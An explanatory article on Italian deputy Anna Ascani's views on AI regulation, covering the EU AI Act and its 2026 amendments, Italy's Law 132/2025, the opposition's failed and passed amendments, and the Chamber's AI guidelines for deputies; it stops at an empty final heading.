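# Anna Ascani on AI regulation: the EU AI Act, Italy's Law 132/2025 and the choice of AI authorities

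## Anna Ascani, the AI Act and the Italian AI bill

Anna Ascani is a vice president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian Parliament, and a member of the Partito Democratico (PD), the main centre-left party opposing Giorgia Meloni's government. In June 2025 she gave the PD's closing speech in the Chamber against the government's bill on artificial intelligence, which became Law 132/2025 three months later.

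Ascani supports the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but opposed Italy's own AI law, Law 132/2025. The AI Act binds companies and public bodies in every member state. The Italian law does much less. It sets principles, names the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in Italy, and leaves many of the details to government decrees.

### AI inside the Chamber

Ascani also chairs the Chamber's Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities, a permanent body of twelve deputies from both the majority and the opposition. The committee sets guidelines for the offices that prepare research and dossiers for deputies, decides who outside the Chamber may have access to that material, and approves the publications plan. It took up generative AI early because those offices spend their time finding, summarising and drafting text, which generative AI also does.

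Between April 2023 and January 2024 the committee held hearings with academics and with staff of Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and in October 2023 it sent a delegation to Seattle and San Francisco. The Italian Chamber of Deputies' resulting report, *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024), proposes to bring AI into the Chamber in three steps, after testing. Officials would first use it to prepare documentation for the scrutiny of bills and government policy. Deputies would then get tools for drafting proposals and monitoring the government. Finally, a public tool would let citizens search parliamentary work in ordinary language. The committee used AI systems to draw up the report's lists of where the experts agreed and disagreed.

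The report also calls for "timely and technology-neutral" regulation, both national and supranational. This is the position of the committee, which also included deputies from the governing parties. In the introduction, Ascani herself describes AI as among the most promising technologies and adds that its risks "cannot and must not be underestimated".

Ascani made the same point at the launch on 14 February 2024. In remarks carried by the news agency ANSA, she described the committee's line as one of deep balance, "né apocalittici né integrati" (neither apocalyptic nor integrated). The phrase comes from Umberto Eco's *Apocalittici e integrati* (1964), a book of essays on mass culture. Eco's "apocalyptic" critics saw comics, television and pop songs as the ruin of culture, while the "integrated" welcomed them without much thought. Eco complained that neither camp looked closely at how these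 things worked. The slogan involves little commitment by itself, but the call for projects that the committee opened the same day gave it some content. The call invited young scholars, universities and research bodies to propose uses of generative AI for tasks that closely match the three steps of the report.

By the summer of 2026 the committee had moved from what the Chamber might build to how deputies should behave. On 30 July it began to examine draft guidelines for deputies and their staff. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* describes a text of 33 pages with four rules:

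- keep a human in control, and check whatever the machine produces before using it;
- keep personal data, confidential papers and unpublished drafts out of public AI tools;
- verify sources, because these systems produce plausible falsehoods;
- disclose the use of AI where it has significantly shaped material meant for the outside world.

Ascani explained the thinking in *Ascani*, an interview with Il Sole 24 Ore whose headline warns against the "uncritical use" of AI in Parliament. She treats human control as the rule from which the others follow. She says that AI should serve as "augmented intelligence", never as an oracle, and that final responsibility lies with the person who uses it. A deputy, for example, might cite case law that an AI system has invented, or overlook a recent statute because the system's overview was incomplete. In both cases, she worries less about the mistake itself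 than about its effect on public trust in Parliament.

Il Sole 24 Ore expected adoption in September, but it came at the start of December 2026, by which time the document had grown to 56 pages. Briotti (2026) reports in *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* that it includes 18 control questions for deputies to ask themselves before, during and after using AI. It also advises them to prefer an ordinary search engine for photographs and well-known facts, partly to reduce data centres' water and energy use. Each deputy should also adopt an office policy for staff and label any deepfake or other synthetic material. These measures are guidance, as Briotti writes that deputies are invited to comply.

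One of the rules, though, is now backed by binding law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required disclosure of deepfakes and of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It would bind an Italian hospital or software company even if Italy had never passed a law on AI. A directive, by contrast, requires each state to reach a result through its own legislation, and its rules have limited force there until the state does so, a step known as transposition. The law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* that the Act covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market. A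 provider, roughly, develops a system and puts it on sale, while a deployer uses it professionally.

The Act's requirements depend on what the AI is used for. In the technical report on one of its draft decrees, the Italian government (2026) lists four risk categories: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

The Act bans practices in the unacceptable-risk category. These include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

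High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the strictest requirements. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses; the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a risk-management process, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show through a conformity assessment that the system complies. For some systems, an outside body carries out that assessment. Deployers also have duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the system.

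For limited-risk systems, the Act mainly requires transparency. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, falls into the last category, on which the Act imposes almost no new obligations.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, did not fit this scheme because they have no single purpose to classify, so the Act regulates them separately. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious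 incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models instead of national authorities, so Italy's dispute over who should supervise AI has little effect on the largest developers' duties for their models.

The AI Act's timetable has changed since Ascani spoke in the Chamber. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026 but did not, because the EU had amended the Act. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", grew out of a package that the Commission published in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days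 before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Omnibus also tightened the Act with two new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The date for the transparency duties remained 2 August 2026. The AI Office also gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement that day, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

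In December 2026 the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models all apply, but the rules for high-risk systems, the longest and most costly part of the Act, are still at least a year away. National supervisors therefore have little to do with high-risk systems for now, which gives a country that has chosen its supervisors badly some time to discover the mistake.

The AI Act applies directly, but each member state must still designate a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or penalties. Each state must also write its own rules on penalties, within ceilings set by the Act, and provide for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test new systems. States may protect workers more strongly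 than the Act does, but they have much less freedom to add requirements for the AI systems themselves, because the Act is meant to create one set of product rules across the EU.

### Law 132/2025

Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, sent their bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, the day before EU governments gave the AI Act final approval. The date appears on the Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the version of the bill that two Senate committees sent to the floor in March 2025. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March. The Chamber's Transport and Productive Activities committees then examined it together, and the Chamber approved it with changes on 25 June, over the PD's objections.

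Both houses of the Italian parliament must pass the same text before a bill becomes law, so the Chamber's changes sent the bill back to the Senate. The Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows the two versions side by side. One of the Chamber's changes protects democratic debate from unlawful interference using AI, whoever is behind it. A speaker singled out this change for praise in the 17 September debate (Italian Senate, 2025), and the Senate gave the bill its final approval that day. The law is dated 23 September and took effect on 10 October 2025, making Italy the first EU country with a general national law on AI, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025).

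The law has 28 articles in six chapters. Chapter I sets out principles, and its opening article promotes a "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI with the human being at the centre (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). One of the firmer provisions requires children under fourteen to have the consent of a parent or guardian to use AI technologies. Article 3(5), which matters more for the politics of the bill, says that the law adds no obligations to those of the AI Act, a point the bar association of Sondrio stresses in *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*. The article refers to duties on AI systems and general-purpose models, so the law can still set rules for how Italian doctors, lawyers or officials use them.

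Chapter II does that sector by sector. In health care, AI may support a diagnosis, but the decision stays with the doctor. Employers must tell workers when they use AI. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use it only to support their own work and must inform their clients. In public administration, the official remains solely responsible for the decision, and in the courts only a judge may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide. Ascani's own rules for deputies contradict very little of this. She and the government she criticizes hold nearly the same position on human control, and their disagreement is about other matters.

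Much of it concerns Chapter III, which provides for a national AI strategy and names two government agencies as Italy's AI authorities. AgID, the agency for digital public services, is the notifying authority, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority. The PD wanted an independent authority instead. The chapter also permits investment of up to one billion euros, through an existing state venture capital fund, in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. Its last article, Article 24, delegates power to the government. Under such a delegation, Parliament sets the aims and criteria, and ministers then write legislative decrees with the force of law. Parliamentary committees give an opinion on the decrees but cannot veto them.

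The remaining chapters are short. Chapter IV confirms that copyright protects works made with the help of AI if they result from a human author's intellectual effort. Chapter V makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading, without their consent, deceptive images, videos or voices of them made or altered with AI. Chapter VI, through the financial invariance clause, requires public bodies to carry out the law without new costs to the public budget.

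Law 132/2025 delegated so much that a good part of Italy's AI law came only afterwards. On 10 June 2026 the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees, summarised in *AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). One covered the authorities' powers, penalties, sandboxes and training, with some provisions on employment. The other covered police use of AI, as well as civil and criminal liability.

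The government adopted the decree on the authorities as Legislative Decree 179/2026 on 7 October 2026, three days before the basic one-year deadline in Article 24 of Law 132/2025. It has been in force since 23 October. According to Studio Cataldi's legal commentary *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the decree confirms AgID and ACN in their roles and makes ACN the single contact point for the EU. It also gives real responsibilities to bodies outside the government's direct control. The Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS oversee high-risk AI in finance, and the Garante, the independent data protection authority, oversees certain sensitive uses such as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice.

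The Italian government drafted the decree on policing and liability with 22 articles. They cover police use of AI, new criminal provisions on the unlawful making and use of AI systems, and procedural rules for people who seek compensation for harm. The decree was still a draft in the summer of 2026, and it is unclear whether ministers have since adopted it.

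## The EU AI Act: why Ascani supports it and thinks rules are not enough

Ascani's fullest public defence of the AI Act comes from the speech in which she attacked the Italian bill, on 25 June 2025. She began with a saying that she had heard dozens of times: the United States innovates, China copies, and the European Union regulates. She conceded that there was some truth in it, and then asked whether Europe could break out of the pattern. In the verbatim record published by the Camera dei deputati (2025), her answer runs roughly like this:

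1. The saying describes something real. The United States is far ahead, China has technology of its own, and the EU was the first to regulate.
2. The EU was right to regulate, because rules create trust and help to reduce the risks.
3. Besides regulating, Europe needs a way to fight concentrations of power, the "new oligarchies" that have grown up around AI.
4. The only way is to develop European systems, including a European cloud (computing power and storage for rent) and European large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Only the 27 member states investing together could compete on that scale.
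5. If Europe does not do this, it can only choose which empire to be a colony of.

Her complaint about the Italian bill concerns the last part of this argument, since the bill brought no new money to build anything with.

She also corrected the saying. She said the American lead owed a good deal to universities, which President Trump was now attacking. China had developed its own proprietary systems, partly in self-defence, and so had a kind of sovereignty. On this account China, the copier in the saying, is better placed than Europe, which has written rules for a technology it mostly buys from others.

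### Do rules create trust?

Ascani said in a single clause of the speech that rules create trust, and did not explain how. The usual reasoning is that a hospital or school cannot inspect an AI system itself, so it will buy one more readily if the law obliges the supplier to test the system and answer for it. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to check whether it holds under the AI Act, because the rules for high-risk systems, which would matter most to a cautious buyer, have never applied.

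Her work in committee shows more clearly what her support for the Act meant in practice. According to the minutes of 28 May 2025 (Camera dei deputati, 2025), the opposition wanted the bill to define an "AI system" as the AI Act does. Ascani called the amendment "innocuous", but the majority voted it down. Alessio Butti, the government's under-secretary for digital policy, then opposed a definition of "AI bias" because, he said, the AI Act contains none and Italian law should stay aligned with it. Ascani replied that she could not see why, in that case, the government had opposed amendments that expressly cited European law. Her point was fair, since the government was citing the AI Act to keep a definition out of the bill while declining to copy the Act's own wording into it.

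She was less convincing on bias itself. She offered "allucinazioni" (hallucinations) as an alternative term in case the government disliked using a foreign word. But a hallucination is a falsehood that a system produces, while bias is a systematic skew against certain groups, and a system can have either without the other. Butti replied that scientists had found it practically impossible to agree on one definition. Giulia Pastorella of the centrist party Azione more usefully pointed out that the AI Act deals with bias without defining it. For example, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and reduce discriminatory results.

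### The Lega's case against EU rules

Andrea Barabotti of the Lega, a party in the governing coalition, spoke just before Ascani in the June debate and blamed the EU for Europe's lag. Barabotti said the EU's rules were well meant but had limited the development of new technologies. Barabotti compared Europe's wish to regulate systems it had not yet built to inventing speed cameras before the combustion engine, and imagined Eugenio Barsanti and Felice Matteucci, the Italians who patented an early engine in the 1850s, worrying about road deaths and deciding to stick with horses.

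A closer comparison than the joke's would be a country that imports its cars and still wants speed limits. Italians already use AI systems every day, foreign companies have built most of them, and the AI Act applies to anyone who puts them on the EU market.

As further evidence, Barabotti said that the United States invested more than 450 billion a year in AI, China more than 300 billion dollars and Europe less than 100 billion, and that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Barabotti gave no source for these figures, but a gap that large is believable. Gruppo 2003 (2026), an association of Italian scientists, puts this year's infrastructure spending by the main American cloud and AI providers alone at about 660 to 725 billion dollars, although that also covers ordinary cloud services, energy and networks.

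A gap in investment does not show what caused it. The first duties under the AI Act had applied for less than five months when Barabotti spoke, and Europe had been behind for much longer. Companies may hold back because they expect rules, and older EU data laws may have played a part, but Barabotti offered no evidence for either.

Barabotti ended his speech with a concern close to the one Ascani then opened with. He warned that without an industrial policy for data centres, Italy and Europe would go on depending on American and Asian platforms to host their sensitive data, and might become merely a "passive market". Both deputies feared this dependence, but they disagreed about whether European rules made it worse. The majority was also divided over those rules. Riccardo Zucconi of Fratelli d'Italia, Meloni's party, spoke after Ascani and praised the bill as a model of cooperation with the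 EU, designed to complete the AI Act in areas that the Act does not cover.

Ascani's view that rules are necessary but insufficient is common in Italy. The management scholar Noci (2026), in *Sovranità digitale e sfida dell'Europa*, compares Europe to a block of flats debating its house rules while the United States and China build empires. In an interview by Feleppa (2026), *AI Act, Epifani*, Stefano Epifani, who heads a foundation for digital sustainability, approves of the Act's safeguards but sees the industrial gap as the real problem. Roberto Baldoni, the founding director of ACN, the agency that Ascani does not want supervising AI, has also argued that regulation is not enough, in an interview with the Politecnico di Milano.

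### Does Europe need its own models?

The EU does depend heavily on foreign technology, even if "colony" is a strong word for it. According to a European Parliament resolution of January 2026, cited by the Rome institute IAI, the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It attracts only about 6% of the world's venture capital for AI and hosts less than 5% of global computing capacity. Roughly 80% of what EU companies spend on software and cloud services goes to American suppliers.

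In June 2026, a year after Ascani's speech, the Trump administration limited non-US citizens' access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In *Techno Polis*, the economist da Empoli (2026) describes the shock this caused in Europe, which had no comparable models to use instead. It is unclear whether the limit still applies, but it gave Ascani's argument an example it had lacked in 2025 of a foreign government deciding which models Europeans could use.

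Da Empoli nevertheless draws a different lesson from it. He agrees that Europe should develop its own technology champions, but argues that Europeans have been the main obstacle. They put too much faith in the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies elsewhere to adopt EU rules, and spent more effort on regulating other people's inventions than on making their own. Complex rules, multiplied across 27 countries, hurt small firms and newcomers first. The single market remains fragmented, and member states obstruct companies from other EU countries. He reckons that even if these problems vanished overnight, European rivals to the American and Chinese giants would still be years away.

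Meanwhile, European companies still need to buy technology. Da Empoli compares the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, the French firm that France's intelligence services have chosen to replace it. ChapsVision has revenues of 200 million euros, while Palantir has revenues of 4.5 billion dollars and spends almost 600 million a year on research and development. Replacing a foreign supplier in this way may make sense for a spy agency. But if Europe did it everywhere, small businesses would get worse products at higher prices, and perhaps weaker protection against cyberattacks, since the big foreign suppliers spend far more on security.

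This objection weakens Ascani's argument more than Barabotti's does, because it starts from the same goal as hers. Ascani asks for joint investment, but money alone would not remove the barriers that da Empoli lists. There is also a tension within her speech. She closed it by calling for wider access to AI, quoting Don Lorenzo Milani, a priest who taught poor children, as saying that a man with a hundred words will always serve a master with a thousand. If access matters most, a small firm or a school in Umbria may be better off this year with a good American tool than with a mediocre European one. Ascani did not say how she would weigh wider access against building AI in Europe.

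Her claim that European systems are the *only* way out is also too strong. Europe already has some models of its own. Mistral, a Paris company, trains large language models and publishes the weights of many of them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A hospital that runs such a model, even a Chinese or American one, on a European server would keep it if a foreign government tried to cut off access. The hospital would depend less on others, though it would still need them for the next version and probably for the chips. The speech overlooks this middle course between owning the technology and being a colony.

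European ownership would not necessarily prevent oligarchies either. A single European company that controlled the continent's cloud and language models would also be an oligarch. Ascani called for "proprietary" European systems without saying who should own them or on what terms others could use them.

Her second reason for wanting European models was language. She quoted President Sergio Mattarella, who had said of linguistic minorities that subjection feeds on deleting words and replacing them with those of the despotism of the day. She argued that the technology is not neutral, because a language model learns from words that somebody has selected. In committee a month earlier, she had warned that generative AI tends to reproduce "mainstream" language because it works from statistics and so favours the majority's outlook. This is a good argument for training models on more Italian and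 other European text, and for letting outsiders see what they were trained on. It is a weaker argument for European ownership, because a model built in Milan with the same statistical methods could favour the majority's outlook as much as one built in California.

The EU has since moved some way in her direction. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission adopted a package on technological sovereignty, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and a strategy for open-source software. Before the adoption, Ceci (2026) wrote in *L’Ue cerca la sovranità digitale* that the package was meant to harmonise the EU's many digital laws and reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. According to Conte (2026), in *Industrial AI, viene prima lo sviluppo o l'adozione?*, the Commission was also backing a new project on AI for industry at the end of November. These plans are based on a diagnosis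 like Ascani's, but they are still a long way from a European cloud and European language models paid for by 27 countries together.

### From "colony" to a "third way"

Ascani has kept to this argument since 2025. That July, at the launch of a book on AI by two PD colleagues, she said the world had only two global players and the EU must either aim for autonomy or become a colony of one of the empires. The news agency Adnkronos also quoted her demanding a common strategy and "unprecedented" investment.

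On 18 November 2026 she made part of the argument again, in a milder tone, at the European Parliament in Brussels. She was addressing the World e-Parliament Conference, a forum on digital technology in parliaments, as chair of the Chamber's documentation committee. Aise's *world e-parliament conference* quotes her as saying that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, computing power and talent that determine how AI develops. This time she called for strong universities and solid public research, so that knowledge does not stay confined to private laboratories.

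Figures from the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey cited by Gruppo 2003, support Ascani's point about the laboratories. Industry produced almost 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and an even larger share in 2025. Public research also partly answers the question of ownership that her 2025 speech left open, because universities can publish what they learn. It is unclear whether they could train a leading model, given how much the American companies spend.

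In her Brussels speech, Ascani also discussed people who stand to lose from AI. She said that protecting the young is only half the task and that the other half falls to schools, which need investment, above all in teachers. Speaking about women, she called for action against deepfakes, unequal access and prejudice in the sources that AI learns from. She also called for training and social protection so that people keep their dignity when the tasks they do disappear.

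She added that whenever rights are at stake, a person must be responsible for the decision. Her position goes further than the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but does not generally require a person to make the decision. It is closer to the Italian law she opposed, under which doctors, officials and judges make the decisions.

Ascani called for the "third way" two weeks later, on 2 December, at a conference on work, AI and international affairs. In Adnkronos' *Ai, Ascani* (2026), she calls AI the number one geopolitical question of the moment and says that Europe should find this way because it risks becoming a colony of either China or the United States. Zazoom's *Ai Ascani* (2026), which carries more of the agency's text, adds that Italy invests "a few million" while the world invests hundreds of billions, and that Europeans risk becoming "subjects"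 as well as a colony.

Most of this is her 2025 argument under a new name. She again uses the image of a colony, and the word "subjects" echoes her earlier quotation from Mattarella. Her use of inequality is new. In 2025 she warned that AI could become an instrument of domination if access to it stayed narrow. Now she says that inequalities between those who have access and those who do not have already grown, and that this refutes "blind enthusiasm" about AI. In the reported remarks, she gives no figures for this and does not explain what the third way would consist of. The details are in her June 2025 argument, which covered a European cloud and language models.

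The comparison between millions and billions also needs care, because the world's hundreds of billions are mostly private money and so a poor yardstick for a government's budget. Law 132/2025 permits a billion euros of state venture capital, which is more than a few million, although it is not new money and is not only for AI.

### The digital omnibus

While Ascani was asking for more than rules, the EU was using the AI Omnibus to loosen and postpone some of its existing rules. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) explains that preparations for the AI Act had fallen behind. Some member states had been slow to name their authorities, and the harmonised standards were late. These standards are technical specifications that companies can follow to show that a high-risk system complies with the law. Without them, companies would have had to guess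 what counted as meeting the requirements. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

The European Parliament gave the changes its final approval in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the Global Compact Network. Besides setting new dates and bans, the changes stop the AI Act from duplicating existing rules on machinery, according to Colombo's *Digital Omnibus*. Critics thought the EU had given away too much. L'Indipendente (2026) reported discontent among civil society groups and described the high-risk rules as the core of the Act. It added that a delay of more than a year is a very long time for a technology that changes this quickly.

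Ascani does not appear to have said anything in public about the omnibus. There is also no known statement by her from March 2024, when the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Her party colleague Brando Benifei was one of the two members who steered the Act through that parliament (Baccini 2024, *Innovation, transparency, and risk*), but his views are not evidence of hers.

Her argument about trust could support either applying the rules on time or postponing them. If rules create trust, postponing the most important ones delays that trust, and Italian hospitals and employers will keep buying high-risk systems without the promised guarantees until at least December 2027. But rules that companies do not know how to follow and authorities are not ready to enforce would not have inspired much confidence in August 2026.

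## The PD's amendments and votes on the bill

The Senate first passed the bill on 20 March 2025, by 85 votes to 42. The Chamber approved an amended version on 25 June by 136 to 94, with 5 abstentions, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September by 77 to 55, with 2 abstentions. The PD opposed the bill in both houses. On the day of the Chamber vote, its deputies published a dossier, *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025), explaining their vote and what the party thought it had won and lost.

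Most of the bargaining took place in the joint committees, where deputies tabled 383 amendments, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025). The majority wanted to move fast, and Butti warned in April that delay would make the bill obsolete. Ascani thought it already was, because it was meant to anticipate parts of the AI Act that had since come into force.

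Majorities often refuse amendments in the second house because any change sends a bill back to the first. By 27 May that reason no longer applied, since the government had tabled an amendment of its own. Ascani and her PD colleague Andrea Casu argued that if the bill had to return to the Senate anyway, the Chamber might as well improve it. On 12 June the committees voted on almost everything from article 3 to article 28 in about two and a half hours, and approved only four PD amendments.

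| Subject | Amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in Italy | Ascani 6.4, identical to Pastorella 6.5 (Azione) and the government's 6.15 | Deletes article 6(2) |
| Small firms | Casu 5.5, identical to Del Barba 5.6 (Italia Viva) | Article 5 now mentions support for Italian industry, "mainly" micro, small and medium-sized firms |
| Training of AI systems | Peluffo 16.3 | Bars duties beyond those of the AI Act |
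| ACN's partners | Ascani 28.2, reworded by the majority | ACN must give priority to Italian and European partners |

The party's dossier does not give these amendments' numbers, but Peluffo 16.3 is the only approved PD amendment that fits its description of the ban on further duties. Article 3(5) already contained a similar ban, so the PD had extended a principle the Senate had accepted. Ascani had first tried to delete all of article 16, which delegates to the government the power to set rules on data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI.

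The clause on small firms requires no spending and contains no specific commitments. Casu had also proposed a support programme for companies, with funding, tax incentives and technical advice, but the committee chairs ruled it inadmissible because it included neither a cost estimate nor a source of funding.

The amendment on ACN was more substantial. Ascani's original version, as summarised by the software trade association AssoSoftware, would have let the agency make cooperation agreements only with Italian or EU companies. The majority proposed giving those companies priority instead. Ascani accepted, though she still preferred her own text, and acknowledged that Italy and Europe lacked some advanced technologies and had to get them elsewhere. Thirteen days later, in the speech about empires and colonies, she left much less room for this kind of compromise.

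### The rule on servers in Italy

The version of article 6(2) that the Senate passed in March required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, to protect national sovereignty and citizens' sensitive data. A ministry could not have used a system hosted in Frankfurt or Dublin, however secure it was. The only exception was for systems used abroad in military operations.

Ascani tabled several alternatives. Amendment 6.4 deleted the paragraph. Amendment 6.9 kept it but changed "must" to "may", so that systems could be installed on servers in Italy where national security, defence or public security required it. Amendment 6.10 did the same for reasons of public order or public security. Amendment 6.11 would have required AI services delivered by satellite to use European or Italian satellites and infrastructure under exclusive national control.

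The security exceptions probably reflect a 2018 EU regulation, which bars member states from requiring non-personal data to stay on their territory unless public security justifies it. Amendment 6.9 was therefore legally safer than the original rule, but it was oddly drafted, because nobody needed permission to put a server in Italy.

The committees never voted on it, because the softer versions fell automatically once the deletion was approved on 12 June. The PD credits the deletion to its own work and that of the other opposition parties. They did ask for it, but the government had tabled the same text, so it would very likely have passed without them. The PD called the result only a partial improvement, since it had wanted stronger protection for data to replace the old rule.

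According to a Senate motion, simple deletion had gone too far. The motion proposed that the government consider allowing public AI systems to run on servers in Italy for reasons of public order or public security. Ascani's amendment 6.10 would have allowed almost exactly that.

Article 5 of the law still directs public authorities to steer their purchasing platforms so that buyers may prefer AI suppliers that keep and process strategic data in Italian data centres and have backup facilities there. Buyers must also respect competition law and avoid discrimination. The Senate had already weakened the preference in March, changing "are preferred" to "may be preferred" through an amendment published by Il diario del lavoro (2025).

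Ascani's amendment 5.15, identical to ones from Italia Viva and the Five Star Movement (M5S), would have added data centres elsewhere in the EU to the provision so that they counted equally with Italian ones, but the committees rejected it. For someone who wants a European cloud, its rejection mattered more than the party's dossier suggests. The law lets an Italian official prefer a data centre in Milan to one in Lyon on the ground of sovereignty, which does nothing to bring the 27 countries' investments together.

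### Labels for AI content

The PD cared most about Ascani's amendment 3.9. According to the text in the Camera dei deputati's *Allegato A* (2025), it would have required labels and a watermark on all content produced with AI. Anyone publishing this content, in any medium, would have had to put a visible notice at the beginning and the end, stating that AI had created it in whole or in part. AGCOM, the communications regulator, would have had sixty days to write the detailed rules.

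On 28 May Casu asked the committees to set amendment 3.9 aside for further work, and Butti agreed. On 12 June, while 3.9 was still pending, the committees rejected another Ascani amendment, 26.02, which contained much the same labelling rule. They rejected 3.9 on 17 June, at a sitting that lasted five minutes. Butti was absent, and an under-secretary from the interior ministry gave the government's opinion.

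The PD tabled it again for the full Chamber as amendment 3.3. Ascani signed first, followed by ten other PD deputies, Francesca Ghirra of the Greens and Left Alliance (AVS) and Emma Pavanelli of M5S. The law does not include the amendment.

The AI Act's rules on deepfakes and on text about matters of public interest now serve part of the same purpose, but Ascani's version was much broader. It would have required two notices even on a newspaper article that a journalist had drafted with AI and then thoroughly edited, whereas the AI Act exempts text under editorial control. So many people use AI for ordinary writing that readers might soon have learned very little from labels on everything.

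### Other amendments that failed

On copyright, the PD backed amendment 25.4, which was identical to one from Azione. Casu explained that it would have required authors' consent before developers trained AI on their works, and complete public registers of the protected works used. It would also have narrowed the exception for research, which he said companies had exploited for commercial purposes. The consent requirement would have reversed the default in existing EU copyright law, which generally lets companies mine works to which they have lawful access unless the rights holder has opted out.

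The committees rejected it, along with a PD amendment that would have deleted the bill's provision on text and data mining. Ascani later said that the majority had been open to doing something for authors but the government had refused. Article 26 of the law added penalties for plagiarism committed with AI, so the PD exaggerates when it says the law has "zero" impact on the exploitation of creative works. But authors still have to find out for themselves who has used their work.

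Another PD amendment, 3.1, would have added fairness and pluralism to the bill's general principles. Ascani defended it partly by criticising publishers who had signed what she considered hasty agreements to use AI in journalism. Casu said he had asked an AI system whether AI should respect such principles, and it had answered that AI without them would be technically dangerous, ethically unacceptable and legally illegitimate. This was weak support for the amendment, since Ascani had just warned that such systems tend to repeat the majority's view. The committees rejected the amendment, but this made little practical difference because article 4 already forbids uses of AI in news that harm the freedom and pluralism of the media, and article 3 includes non-discrimination among its principles.

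Ascani also spoke for amendment 24.19, which she had co-signed, on training school staff to teach and use AI. She proposed widening the topics covered by the teacher training that a 2015 law already provided for. The request was modest, and she said she could not understand why a government that had shown interest in the subject refused it.

The committees also rejected PD amendments on employment. These would have required employers to consult unions before introducing AI, stated that employers remain responsible for managing staff when AI is involved, and given unions and employers' associations seats on the new observatory on AI at work. Vinicio Peluffo of the PD pointed out that the Productive Activities committee had unanimously called for involving both groups at the end of its own inquiry into AI. The minutes record no explanation from the majority.

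### Bias, hallucination and an outdated definition

The definition of "AI bias" debated on 28 May came from M5S, not the PD. Ascani offered "hallucinations" as another name for AI bias. The definition covered AI systems that systematically and without justification produce worse results for members of particular social groups. Christian Di Sanzo of the PD gave the example of software that compares job applicants' CVs. Such software could mark women down year after year without stating anything false about them. Inventing a degree that an applicant did not have would be a hallucination, which could affect applicants from any group.

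The remedies also differ, because an employer can catch an invented degree by checking one CV but can find the bias only by comparing results across many applicants. Defining bias as "hallucination" in the law would have led people to look for the wrong fault. Butti was right to reject the substitute, although legislators can choose a definition for a particular purpose even when scientists haven't agreed on one. He did agree that data quality needed attention.

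The texts suggest that Ascani's charge that the government was inconsistent about the AI Act was wrong, though it looks fair from the debate alone. After a change in the Senate, the bill already defined an AI system by reference to the Act. The M5S amendment that Ascani had called innocuous would instead have defined it as a program developed using techniques listed in the Act's Annex I. That wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft. In the final Act, Annex I lists product safety laws and contains no AI techniques. The amendment would have put a broken reference into Italian law, so the committees did well to reject it, whether or not anyone had noticed the problem.

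### How well Ascani's complaints hold up

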